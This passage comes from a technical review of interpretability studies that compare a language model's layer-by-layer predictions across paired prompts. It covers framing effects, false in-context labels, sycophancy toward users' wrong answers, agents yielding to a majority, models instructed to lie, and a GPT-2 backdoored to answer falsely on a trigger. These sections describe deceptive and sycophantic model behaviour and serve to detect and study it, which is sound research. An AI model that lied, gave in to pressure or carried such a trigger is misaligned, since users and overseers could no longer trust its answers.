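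The published examples raise the same doubt about other items. One base scenario describes a disaster that "might extinguish human civilization". The value-tinted version calls the disaster "certain and absolute" and describes sacrificing a child as the only way to prevent it. In a temporal example, a community's "immediate needs" become its "enduring needs". The language model that checked whether the rewrites preserved the facts gave both full marks. A model can consistently change its answer when a possible disaster becomes a certain one, so some of the flips may be sensible responses to new content.

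Hwang and colleagues also argue that framing shifts the answer probabilities more than paraphrasing does. Under value-tinted narration, 30.5% of Llama's answers flipped with an L1 distance of at least 0.3, compared with 3.9% under paraphrase. They describe 0.3 as a shift of 30 percentage points, but it is more likely a shift of 15. It would be 30 if they had halved the sum of the two options' changes, but a halved distance lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation could not exceed 0.5, and they report 0.714 for Qwen. A later table also gives 20.9% instead of 30.5%, with the same total flip rate. The contrast with paraphrasing is large enough to hold despite both problems, but the exact split between large and small shifts is unreliable.

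### Where the flipped decisions separate

For the lens analysis, Hwang and colleagues computed the gap shift at the decision token, with the model's original choice as the first option. They plotted the difference in gap shift between items that flipped and items that didn't. In all three models, this difference stayed close to zero through the early and middle layers, then grew sharply in the last few. Under temporal framing, it reached about 1.0 in Qwen and 0.25 in Llama. Under value-tinted narration, small differences appeared from the middle of the network onwards.

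Sorting the items by whether they flipped produces the separation at the last layer, so the separation is not a discovery. For example, an item with a base option gap of 1 flips if its gap shift is below −1, because the gap then falls below zero, and keeps its answer if the shift is above −1. Random sampling blurs this boundary a little. The two groups would separate even if the flips had nothing to do with framing.

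The layer where the separation begins is more informative. Suppose that the gap shift were just accumulated noise, with each layer adding an independent random amount of the same typical size. Given the final shift $\Delta_L$, the expected shift at layer $\ell$ would then be

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_\ell \mid \Delta_L] = \frac{\ell}{L}\,\Delta_L$$

so the groups would separate along a straight line, with half of the final difference in place halfway through the network. A curve that stays flat and then rises steeply doesn't fit this account. It suggests that the later layers contribute most of the difference that the lens can decode. Chlenski and colleagues found a similar late rise when they deleted sentences from prompts, and they did normalise the hidden states.

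The sign of the difference is harder to interpret. A flipped item moves away from the original choice, so its final gap shift is negative, and we would expect the flipped group's shift minus the unflipped group's to be negative too. Yet flips with large probability shifts and flips with small ones often diverge in opposite directions. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to short-term and long-term wording having different effects. Different base gaps could also cause it. An item that barely flips, from a gap of 0.2 to −0.2, has a shift of −0.4, while an item that goes from 5 to 3 keeps its answer but has a shift of −2. The flipped item's shift minus the unflipped item's is +1.6, although both items moved towards the alternative. Comparing flipped and unflipped items with similar base gaps would remove this problem.

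It is also unclear whether the study normalised the hidden state before applying the unembedding matrix. The paper's formula multiplies the two directly, its appendix mentions no normalisation step, and it has no link to code. The mathematics study's formula also omits the step. Authors sometimes leave it out of a formula but include it in the code, so the omission doesn't prove an error. If the code omits it too, that could exaggerate the late rise or, with some software libraries, create an artificial jump at the last layer. This is worth checking because Mistral's curve drops sharply at that layer under temporal framing.

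### What a flat early curve leaves open

Hwang and colleagues conclude from the flat part of the curve that framing doesn't alter the model's intermediate representations of meaning. The curve can't support this because it shows the difference between two groups, so any effect that framing has on both groups equally cancels out. If the new wording lowered the option gap by 0.5 in every item at layer 12, the curve at layer 12 would still be zero. The gap shift also wouldn't reflect a change in how the model represents the scenario unless that change already affected the choice of letter.

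They also looked at which tokens dominate the decoded shifts. For value-tinted narration, which flips the most answers, these were mostly word fragments and tokens from several languages. They interpret this as a reorganisation spread over many value-related directions, but a lens that decodes the difference badly would also produce such tokens. Under vividness, Llama's decoded shifts included "tie" and "tied", which they interpret as internal ambivalence. But the prompt lists "tie" as an allowed answer, so the lens was probably decoding a third answer that Llama might have given. Neither the A-minus-B gap nor the majority vote includes that answer, because the analysis discards "tie" replies.

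### A repair at an earlier layer

Better evidence about the earlier layers comes from VALIGN, a method meant to prevent the flips. It starts with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that tells the model to look past urgency and vividness and rely on its core values. At one layer, it then adds a vector derived from the model's own account of its values to the hidden state at the last input token. Finally, it removes four directions along which temporal and vivid wording had changed the hidden state most. The chosen layer is 22 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and 18 of 28 in Qwen.

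| Average flip rate | No repair | Instruction alone | Full VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

In Qwen, a general instruction of this kind achieves almost all of the reduction without changing the hidden states. The Llama results better support the idea that the internal steps matter. Under temporal framing, the instruction alone reduced Llama's flips from 30.2% to 21.2%, and combining it with removing the four directions reduced them to 12.5%. This suggests that layer 22, several layers before the lens curve rises, already contained a framing difference that affected the answer.

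The removal could also have reduced the flips by making Llama less responsive to the prompt in general, and a model that gives the same answer to both wordings can still be wrong. Accuracy on the role-conflict questions gives some cause for concern. With VALIGN, Llama lost 14.3 percentage points under temporal framing, and Mistral lost 18.8 under value-tinted narration. But Qwen gained accuracy on the same questions, and all three models improved on triage.

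Other attempted fixes seemed to make the problem worse. Telling the models to evaluate the options objectively raised the average flip rate to between 50.7% and 53.1%, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. Asking them to reason first had a similar or larger effect. Hwang and colleagues describe this as amplified sensitivity to framing, but they note that these prompts also shift the models' base answers, so many of the flips may be responses to the new instruction rather than to the framing.

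The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a stranger result, with a flip rate of 86.1% without repair. Even changing the vividness, which had no more effect than a paraphrase in the 8B model, flipped 86.4% of answers. With only two options, the model would have to reverse most of its answers after a mild change of wording. A mistake in matching the labels seems more likely, so the reported fall to 38.2% with VALIGN isn't strong evidence that the method works on larger models.

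### Reworded mathematics problems

The mathematics study paired each of 677 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, with a version that has a different name or number format. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B changed their final answers in 28.8% to 45.1% of the pairs, more often when the number format changed than when the name changed. The models always output the most probable next token, so random sampling didn't cause these changes.

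Most of these rates are higher than the paraphrase rates in the framing study. One likely reason is that the models here write out a solution before giving the answer, while those in the framing study answered with a single token. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can grow over the course of the solution.

In Mistral, the decoded top tokens first differed at layer 9.1 on average when the answer flipped and at layer 11.6 when it didn't. This is what we would expect if early disagreement contributes to flips. But even prompt pairs whose answer stayed the same typically disagreed by the middle of the network, so a disagreement at layer 12 doesn't mean the answer will change.

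The gap of 2.5 layers could also arise because the flipped pairs are slightly more likely to differ at every layer, without any special event at layer 9. Ignoring the limit of 32 layers, an 11% chance of differing at each layer puts the average first difference at layer 9.1, and an 8.6% chance puts it at 11.6.

The study therefore proposed another measure, the Cascading Amplification Index, which describes how much the divergence between the two runs grows from layer to layer. It can be calculated from the lens readings without running the model again. The index predicted flips better than the first divergence layer in two of the three models. Such predictions are usually scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study's values ranged from 0.54 to 0.68, so at best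 the index would rank the flipped pair higher about two times in three. The index therefore gives some information about flips, but too little to predict whether a particular answer will flip.

The lens readings are also hard to relate to the answers. At the last token of the problem, the model predicts the first word of its written solution. If that word is a character's name, a name swap makes the top tokens differ even when the arithmetic is identical. Just before the final number, the lens would show the answer itself, but by then the two written solutions may differ. At either position, the first divergence layer doesn't show where the original change of wording began to affect the result.

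### What patching and repair recovered

The mathematics study next used activation patching, copying hidden states between the two runs to see whether the original answer returned. Of 60 failures in each model, patching at least one layer recovered 43 in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. The study calls Llama's failures "localized", Mistral's "distributed" and Qwen's "entangled".

Llama is clearly different from the other two. The distinction between Mistral and Qwen is much less secure, because a split as uneven as 3 to 0 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if both had the same underlying recovery rate. It is further complicated by a second test, which switched off the attention or the multilayer perceptron at each layer and counted the layers where this restored the answer. Llama had about 4 to 7 such layers per problem, depending on the component and the type of edit.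 Mistral had about 0.4 to 1.3, and Qwen had 0.9 to 2.3, even though no patch had recovered any of Qwen's answers. Some of these recoveries may be luck, because switching off part of a network disturbs the whole computation.

The study tried to repair the failures with steering vectors, which add an average difference between hidden states, and fine-tuning, which retrains selected layers. These repairs recovered only 12.2% of the failures in Llama, 7.2% in Qwen and 5.2% in Mistral. The best single result was 18.2%, for fine-tuning on Llama's name swaps. The same method recovered 7.6% on number changes.

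Patching probably did better than steering in Llama (43 of 60 versus 12.2%) because a patch copies the state from a run on the same problem that gave the right answer, while a steering vector is an average over 100 other problems and has to work on new ones. The low rates in the other two models may not reflect repair at all. In Qwen, steering and fine-tuning recovered exactly the same shares of name swaps (8.1%) and number changes (6.8%). This could happen if a few borderline answers return to the right value after almost any disturbance. A comparison with random changes of the same size is missing and would test this explanation.

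### Why "early" and "late" can both be right

A difference between two filler words can determine the first divergence layer. The framing study's curve averages many items and rises only when the preference between two particular options differs between flipped and unflipped items. In a single pair of runs, the first divergence can easily appear at layer 9 and the difference in preference at layer 28.

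The tasks differ too. In a forced choice, the last layers select between two labels at one position, while the mathematics answers depend on a long passage of generated text. A researcher would have to compute both statistics on the same prompts at the same position to find out how much of the conflict is due to the statistics. Until then, the two results don't support a general claim that changes of wording take effect in early or late layers.

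### Distances between hidden states and between predictions

Scott and colleagues applied different measures to the same pairs of runs, using words with two meanings. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine distance between the hidden states rose from 0.07 in the early layers to 0.22 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.17 in the late ones. The KL divergence between the decoded predictions kept rising, from 2.1 to 10.7 to 16.5 nats. In Llama 3.2 3B, the median cosine distance was 0.48 in both the first seven layers and the last eleven, but the decoded predictions differed least in the early layers. A researcher who looked only at the predictions would miss a large early difference between the runs.

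It is less clear that the difference comes from the two meanings. Scott and colleagues describe reading the hidden state at the ambiguous word. One of the pairs is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". At "pen", the model has processed the same words in both sentences, so the hidden states must be identical. Either such pairs contribute a distance of zero, or the code reads a later position, where the words themselves differ. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", so the model has little basis for distinguishing the meanings there.

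A control experiment with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", gave much smaller distances (0.11 in Llama's early layers). But the sentences in these pairs contain the same words, while many of the ambiguous pairs have little in common besides the target word. A better control would use the same meaning of "bank" in two unrelated sentences.

The high KL values also suggest that the lens lacked its normalisation step. The smoothing that prevents division by zero limits each token's log ratio to about 23 nats, so an average of 16.5 means the two predictions barely overlap, which is implausible for GPT-2 on ordinary sentences. The cosine distances don't depend on the normalisation step, so the large hidden-state differences in the early and middle layers are more trustworthy than the late peak in KL.

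Scott and colleagues then copied the hidden state from one context into the other and measured how many of the source context's ten most probable next tokens appeared in the new prediction. For words with unrelated meanings, the overlap was 23% to 34% in early layers, 66% to 79% in middle layers and 95% to 97% in late ones. The high overlap in late layers is almost inevitable if the prediction comes from the patched position, because few layers remain that could change it. The middle-layer overlap is more informative because it suggests that the hidden states there already contain most of what will determine the top predictions, well before the layers where the decoded predictions differ most.

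## What happens under pressure, false examples and instructions to deceive

A moral dilemma has no agreed answer, so when a new wording flips the model's decision, neither run is clearly wrong. Other researchers have compared prompts on questions that do have a right answer. They change the prompt to push the model towards a wrong one, for example with mislabelled examples, a user's mistaken opinion or an instruction to lie. These comparisons can test the popular hypothesis that the model computes the right answer in its middle layers and the later layers suppress it. If so, the right answer should lead at some middle layer of the run under pressure and lose that lead before the last layer.

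### Examples with false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, made an early comparison of this kind. They gave a model up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", then a new item to label. The base prompt had correct labels. In the changed prompt they swapped the labels consistently, so every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". They ran 11 models on 14 datasets and used the logit lens to get a prediction at every layer.

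They measure accuracy at each layer. In a task with two labels, they count the correct label as the model's choice when its probability is above its median over the dataset, so a constant bias towards one label, in the model or in the lens, cancels out. But accuracy is a coarser measure than disagreement on individual questions. Two runs that each get 60% of two-option questions right could give different answers to as many as 80% of them.

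In the early layers, the false labels made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy with correct labels and accuracy with false ones then separated at what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layer, where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Pythia-6.9B it happened around layer 9, and in Llama 2 7B between layers 13 and 17. In the later layers, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct labels and to fall with false ones.

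Dropping the later layers, as the logit lens does, therefore improved the answers to misleading prompts. The table compares each full model's average accuracy with the accuracy of a reading taken after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX.

| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, late layers dropped | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers dropped |
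|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Of these three models, only GPT-J improved much. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so GPT-NeoX's gain could be noise. Llama 2 7B also did better at layer 19 than at its final layer on all 14 datasets.

GPT-J's gain means that on at least 10% of the questions, the right label was ahead at layer 16 and a wrong one was ahead at the end, as the hypothesis predicts. But at layer 16, accuracy was already 16 points lower with false labels than with correct ones, and the final gap was 28 points. More than half of the gap had therefore appeared before the layers that supposedly suppress the answer. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when the labels were correct, so part of the gain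 may be unrelated to false examples.

### The heads that copy false labels

Attention consists of many parallel heads, each with its own pattern of attending to earlier tokens. When Halawi and colleagues removed only the attention heads after layer 16, GPT-J's accuracy on mislabelled prompts rose to 47.6%, almost as high as when they removed the whole layers. Removing only the multilayer perceptrons raised it to 38.0%. Late attention therefore causes most of the decline in accuracy over those layers, presumably because the heads attend to the false labels in the examples.

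To find the heads responsible, they scored each one on whether it reads the labels of examples from the same class as the new item:

$$PM = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the head's attention from the new item to the label of example $i$, and $K$ is the number of labels. In a toy task, when the new item was "beet", one high-scoring head attended to the false label "sport" that followed other vegetables, such as "garlic" and "kale".

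They then set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of all heads, to zero. This narrowed the gap between correct and false labels by 38.9% on average, while zeroing five random heads hardly helped. They had chosen the heads on the toy task and tested them on the 14 other datasets, so the choice wasn't tailored to the test. The rest of the gap could come from heads they didn't find. Zeroing a head may also do some damage, which would hide part of the benefit.

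They also applied the lens to each head's output separately, again on the toy task. The five heads raised the false label's logit above the correct label's by 6.5 on average, compared with −0.04 for random heads. Normalising one head's output alone usually scales it up, so 6.5 probably overstates what the heads contribute to the real prediction, though the contrast with random heads is still clear.

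Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model simply learns from the examples that "negative" means positive in this prompt, which would leave no truth to suppress. They replaced the two labels on film reviews with "A" and "B". Stopping early did no better than guessing with these labels, whereas it had beaten guessing with the real words. The middle layers therefore rely on the ordinary meaning of the labels. This may be a shallow association between a word like "wonderful" and the label "positive", which needn't involve a judgement that the examples are wrong.

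Belrose and colleagues later found the same pattern with the tuned lens in more models, including BLOOM-560M, from a family in which the logit lens often fails. This makes the result less likely to be an artifact of the logit lens. Both groups also studied prompt injection, in which inserted text is meant to replace the user's instructions, and Halawi and colleagues' preliminary analysis again found better answers in earlier layers. Results for other kinds of pressure are less consistent.

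### A user's mistaken opinion

Wang and colleagues compared exam questions with and without a user's wrong answer, and their results give the hypothesis little support. Across seven models of similar size, the user's opinion led the model to choose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the relative scores of the answer options were similar under the two prompts through layer 10 and separated around layers 16 to 19. The correct answer pulled ahead when the model saw only the question. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the user's answer pulled ahead instead, and the correct answer never gained a strong lead at any layer.

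This looks more like the correct answer failing to form than forming and then disappearing. Wang and colleagues conclude the same when discussing the curve, although their title and abstract describe the opinion as overriding the model's knowledge. Their curves are averages, so they could hide a minority of questions on which the correct answer led early.

They tested causation with activation patching in both directions. Copying a hidden state from the plain run into the opinion run reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse raised it to 47%. But they patched Llama at layer 32, its last layer. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after that layer, so the patched run has to give the other run's answer. In Qwen2.5 7B they patched layer 27 of 28, which is the last layer if numbering starts at 0 and the second-to-last if it starts at 1.

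The numbers are close to what such a swap would produce. In related prompts where the user also claimed a level of expertise, Llama agreed 46% to 49% of the time, which matches the 47%. Llama gets about 64% of these exam questions right, so without any opinion it would pick a randomly chosen wrong option about 12% of the time. Subtracting 36 percentage points from 48% leaves roughly the same figure. The experiment confirms that the last hidden state determines the answer, which is true of every transformer. Patching at layers 16 to 19 would have tested whether the earlier shift matters.

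All such changed prompts name a letter, so the model might just be copying it. In another comparison, Wang and colleagues attributed the opinion to a third person ("they believe") and named a letter in the same way. Agreement was 13.6 percentage points higher on average in the first-person version, so copying can't be the whole explanation. The KL divergence from the plain prompt was negligible until about layer 24 for both versions, then rose faster and further for the first-person one.

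### Pressure when the model reasons first

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, studied similar pressure with and without written reasoning. They added a suggested answer to a question, introduced by either "I think the answer might be" or "A Stanford professor suggests". The suggested answer was wrong and differed from the model's own. The table shows how often two models switched to the suggested answer on questions they had originally answered correctly.

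| Model | User, direct answer | User, after reasoning | Professor, direct answer | Professor, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning made most of the models more resistant, but it made Claude 3.5 Sonnet less resistant on these questions. The professor's effect on Qwen also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results, where Qwen agreed slightly less with a third-person expert (34.1%) than with a user who claimed expertise (39.5%). This may be because Feng and colleagues' user is tentative ("might be"). A disagreement curve describes the effect of one particular sentence, and another sentence of the same kind may have the opposite effect.

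Feng and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three open models and measured the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of the suggested one. At the first output position, with no suggestion in the prompt, this gap was near zero through the early and middle layers and then rose steeply. With a suggestion, the final layer favoured the suggested answer, but less so when the prompt asked for reasoning, even though the model had not yet written any.

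Feng and colleagues infer that the request for reasoning by itself reduces the suggestion's influence. A simpler explanation is that a model about to reason will begin with a word such as "Let's", so neither answer is a likely next token. That alone may make the gap between them smaller.

They then divided each piece of written reasoning into ten equal segments and repeated the lens reading across them. When reasoning had corrected the answer, the reading first favoured the suggested answer, then shifted to the original one. When reasoning had introduced the error, the reading shifted from the original answer to the suggested one. When the model followed the suggestion both with and without reasoning, the reading leaned steadily further towards the suggestion.

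Feng and colleagues grouped the cases by final answer, so the curves had to end on the sides they did. The gradual movement is more informative, and it is evidence against the idea that the prompt settles the answer before the reasoning starts. But the main analysis doesn't intervene on the hidden states, so the shift could result from what the model has already written. In the corrected cases, the right answer emerges late, the opposite of what the suppression hypothesis predicts. The model's written reasoning seldom explains the change. In most of these cases, GPT-4o, used as a judge, detected neither a rejection of the suggestion nor any extra discussion of it.

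### Forbidden words

The clearest rise and fall appears in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, which asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers. The changed prompt told the model not to use the expected word, as in asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The model's most probable answer still contained the forbidden word for 624 questions. In random samples, the rate at which the model used the forbidden word rose from 5% when the word's original probability was below 0.2 to 44% when it was at least 0.8.

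The logit lens gave the forbidden word almost no probability until layer 22 of 28 (numbered from 0). Its probability then rose under both prompts. It peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed, but kept rising when the model failed. For words with an original probability of at least 0.8, the average final probability was 0.22 when the model obeyed and 0.86 when it failed.

The study sorted the questions by outcome, so it was bound to find a difference at the last layer. But the model could have followed the instruction by keeping the word's probability low at every layer, and instead the probability rose before it fell. So a model can form an answer and then suppress it, at least when it is instructed to do exactly that.

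Activation patching shows that the suppression comes late in the network. The study replaced the hidden state at the decision token with the one from the base prompt, one layer at a time. It then measured how much the forbidden word's probability changed, using 125 runs in which the model avoided the word and 125 in which it didn't.

| Layer of the patch | Change when the model had obeyed | Change when the model had failed |
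|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| 20–23 | up by 0.01 to 0.06 | down by 0.05 to 0.14 |
| 24–25 | up by 0.02 to 0.07 | down by 0.14 to 0.15 |
| 26 | up by 0.24 | down by 0.11 to 0.14 |
| 27 (last) | up by 0.38 | down by 0.11 to 0.14 |

A patch at layer 27 reproduces the base run's output, so the last row gives the total effect of the instruction in the obedient runs, 0.38, and isn't evidence about mechanism. In the row for layers 24 and 25, the patched decision token holds a state computed without the instruction, yet the probability recovers by at most 0.07. The last two layers must therefore apply most of the suppression, using information about the instruction that attention brings in from earlier positions.

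In the failures, removing the instruction's effect made the forbidden word less likely, because naming the word had primed the model to use it. Over the full dataset, the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. The author also expected failures to involve more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not". That pattern occurred in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so it doesn't explain the failures.

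To see which components were responsible, the study split the forbidden word's final logit into the amount each component contributed. At layer 27, for strongly favoured words, the multilayer perceptron added 9.7 in the successes and 12.4 in the failures, while attention subtracted 1.2 and 0.8. These numbers cover only the forbidden word's logit, and its probability doesn't change if the same component raises the competing words' logits by as much.

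All of these results come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the author reran every experiment. The first version applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer, and its patching code reused a state that earlier patches had altered.

### Agents that give in to a majority

The answer might also survive in part, and *Silent Dissent* tests for this by looking for an unstated step on the way to it. An AI agent first completes a sentence such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", which requires identifying Spain first. Three scripted agents then all answer "Rome", the capital of a different country, and nobody mentions Spain. When the first agent then says "Rome" too, the study scores how often "Spain" is still among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, compared with an unrelated country. A score of 0 means there is no trace of the unstated step,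 and 1 means it is always there.

| Model | Agents that gave in | Logit lens, top 100 | J-lens, top 10 | J-lens, top 100 | J-lens, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In three of the four models, the Jacobian lens often ranks the original premise among the top 100 tokens after the agent has given in, while the logit lens rarely does. The premise is seldom near the very top, so with a limit of 10 tokens the result disappears in every model except Qwen3.5-4B.

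The difference between the lenses also depends on the threshold. When the study compared ranks without a threshold, the J-lens ranked the premise 3 to 25 times higher than the unrelated entity, depending on the model. The logit lens did about as well in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better in Gemma, although in both models it mostly ranked the premise outside the top 100.

The choice of layers also favours the J-lens in two models. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers chose layers where the J-lens had beaten the logit lens on practice data, so their test shows only that the advantage persists when agents give in. For Gemma, they chose layers using a rule that didn't involve the logit lens, so its result of 0.24 against 0.05 is the fairest comparison. They had predicted no difference for Gemma.

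The agent's own first answer stays in the transcript, so the model might be recovering "Spain" from "Madrid". The researchers therefore replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)". Agents that gave in still had the premise in all four models, with J-lens scores of 0.43, 0.29, 0.37 and 0.25 in the order of the table. The model can evidently work out the premise from the question alone while it states the majority's answer. Replacing the first answer also changed how often agents gave in, from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 90% to 71% for Llama.

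The agent may identify the country as Spain without going on to work out the answer that follows. To test this, the researchers added the J-lens direction for the original premise to the hidden state. This brought back the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they used an unrelated entity. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama, although steering directly towards the original answer worked in all four models. The researchers chose the steering strength after seeing the results, so these figures are exploratory. They show that the two Qwen models could still get from the premise to the answer with help, but not whether they had already done so before the steering.

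A low score is hard to interpret. In another test, a coordinator ordered each agent to give a specified wrong answer whatever it believed. The agents complied, and the premise scored 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and almost zero in the other three models. The order gave the agents no reason to revise their own answers, but an agent told what to say may not work out its own answer at all.

### Is the right answer computed and then suppressed?

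Suppression occurs, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general explanation for wrong answers under pressure. It fits the results for forbidden words and a minority of GPT-J's errors on mislabelled prompts. The average curves for prompts that include a user's opinion don't show it. In *Silent Dissent*, the information that survives is a premise, which may or may not have led to an answer.

Even when the right answer leads and then loses, it could have led by chance. Suppose four options take the lead at random in the layers before the model favors any of them, so that the right one leads at each layer a quarter of the time. Over five independent layers, it would lead at least once on $1 - 0.75^5$, or 76%, of the questions, and this would look like suppression whenever the model ended on the user's answer. A fair test would also count how often a wrong option that the user didn't suggest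 takes the lead, and check that the right answer does so more often.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tests directly whether the logit lens can recover a truth that the model suppresses. Nyoma trained GPT-2 to answer simple factual questions correctly, except when a trigger preceded the question, in which case it was trained to answer wrongly. In the triggered runs, the logit lens recovered the truth from intermediate layers in only 5% to 15% of cases. Nyoma concludes that this doesn't support the suppression hypothesis, and attributes the result to intermediate layers that don't decode cleanly.

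Poor decoding is plausibly part of the explanation, since the logit lens misses much of what GPT-2's middle layers encode. But the paper doesn't report how often the lens finds the truth in the same layers when the model answers honestly. If that rate is also about 15%, the low figure isn't evidence about lying. The sample is also small, since 5% to 15% of the 20 held-out facts would be one to three facts. Training also taught the model to produce a wrong answer straight from the trigger, so it may not have needed to retrieve the truth first.

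In the lying runs, the lens's top token varied more from layer to layer than in honest runs, enough to tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.92. The hidden states were also more complex than those of a second model that Nyoma had trained only on the wrong answers. He interprets this as conflict between the lie and the known truth. However, the trigger appears only in the lying runs and could cause some of the difference. In a later experiment on a Qwen model, he matched prompt lengths, and the difference in complexity remained. Pushing the hidden states towards honesty raised the number of correct answers on the 20 facts only from 7.7 to 10.0, averaged over three runs.

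Probes seem to give a more favourable result. A linear probe is a classifier trained to read one property from a hidden state. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether statements were true and told them to answer either honestly or incorrectly. The instruction to deceive reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements from 97% to 10%. Under every prompt, probes could predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives in the middle layers and that later layers switch the answer, but acknowledge that probes can't prove this.

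The inference has a gap because, with two possible answers, the required lie is always the opposite of the truth. A probe could therefore predict the lie equally accurately whether the hidden state encodes the lie or the truth. If it encodes the truth, the probe only needs to reverse the sign. The methods section describes training a separate probe for each prompt, so the sign can differ between prompts.

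The probe trained on the honest runs would separate these possibilities if it were applied to the deceptive runs, because its predictions would match either the truth or the lie. Long and colleagues write that a single boundary predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts. Taken literally, that would mean the middle layers already encode the lie, which contradicts a late switch from truth to lie.

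They also split the hidden states into finer features and found that honest and deceptive runs on statements about cities diverged most sharply around layers 10 to 15 in Llama. This agrees with Huan and colleagues, who found that the last position receives the result of an instruction to lie at about layer 13. The divergence may reflect the instruction itself, so it doesn't show that the answer has changed by then.

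Probes and lenses usually read the last position before the answer, but the truth may appear at another position. In Huan and colleagues' example of a lie about Australia's capital, the true answer appeared at the question mark, so a curve drawn only at the decision token would suggest that the model had never worked it out.

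## Testing whether the disagreement affects the answer

A disagreement curve is correlational. It can show that two runs decode to different answers at layer 20, but the lens only reads the hidden states and doesn't alter them. That difference might change the final answer, or it might be a side effect of the new wording that later layers don't use, while the real influence reaches the answer through another token position. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change a hidden state and see whether the answer changes too. Lincroft and colleagues call such methods interventional, and methods like the lens observational. Several participants in their workshop described this kind of intervention unprompted when asked what they would want in a tool.

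### Copying one run's state into the other

The usual intervention is activation patching, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe as three runs. For a prompt pair, the researcher first runs the base prompt, saves the hidden state at one layer and one position, and records the final option gap, $g$. The second run uses the changed prompt and gives the final gap $g'$. The third run repeats the changed prompt, but the researcher overwrites the hidden state at the chosen layer and position with the saved one. The remaining layers then compute as usual and produce a new gap, $g_{\text{patched}}$. Recovery is the share of the changed prompt's effect that the patch undoes:

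$$R = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g'}{g - g'}$$

Recovery is 0 if the patch leaves the gap unchanged and 1 if it restores the base gap. In the earlier example, the final gap was 2.4 under the base prompt and −0.4 under the changed one. If a patch brings the gap to 1.0, recovery is (1.0 + 0.4)/(2.4 + 0.4), or 50%.

The table adds invented patching results to that example. The last two columns come from patching all the reworded tokens at once.

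| Layer | Share of final gap shift decoded by the lens | Gap after patching decision token | Recovery | Gap after patching reworded tokens | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | −0.4 | 0% | 2.3 | 96% |
| 16 | 4% | 1.0 | 50% | 0.9 | 46% |
| 24 | 43% | 2.1 | 89% | −0.3 | 4% |
| 32 | 100% | 2.4 | 100% | −0.4 | 0% |

Here the effect of the new wording is at the reworded tokens in the early layers and moves to the decision token around layer 16, but the lens doesn't show it there until layer 24.

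Recovery is unstable when the two prompts give nearly the same gap. If $g$ and $g'$ differ by only 0.1, a rounding error of that size can produce a recovery of 100%. It is safer to exclude such pairs or report only the numerator, in logits.

Patching the reworded tokens also requires prompts with the same number of tokens, so that each saved state has a counterpart in the other run. Rewording often changes the number of tokens. In that case, the researcher can select pairs of equal length or patch only at the final tokens that both prompts share.

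Some earlier studies corrupted a single prompt with random noise instead of writing a second one. When Zhang and Nanda did this with GPT-2 XL on factual questions, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was no longer prominent when they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They suspect that noise puts the model into states it doesn't normally reach. A two-prompt study avoids this problem because its changed prompt is ordinary text.

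### Why patching the last layer always works

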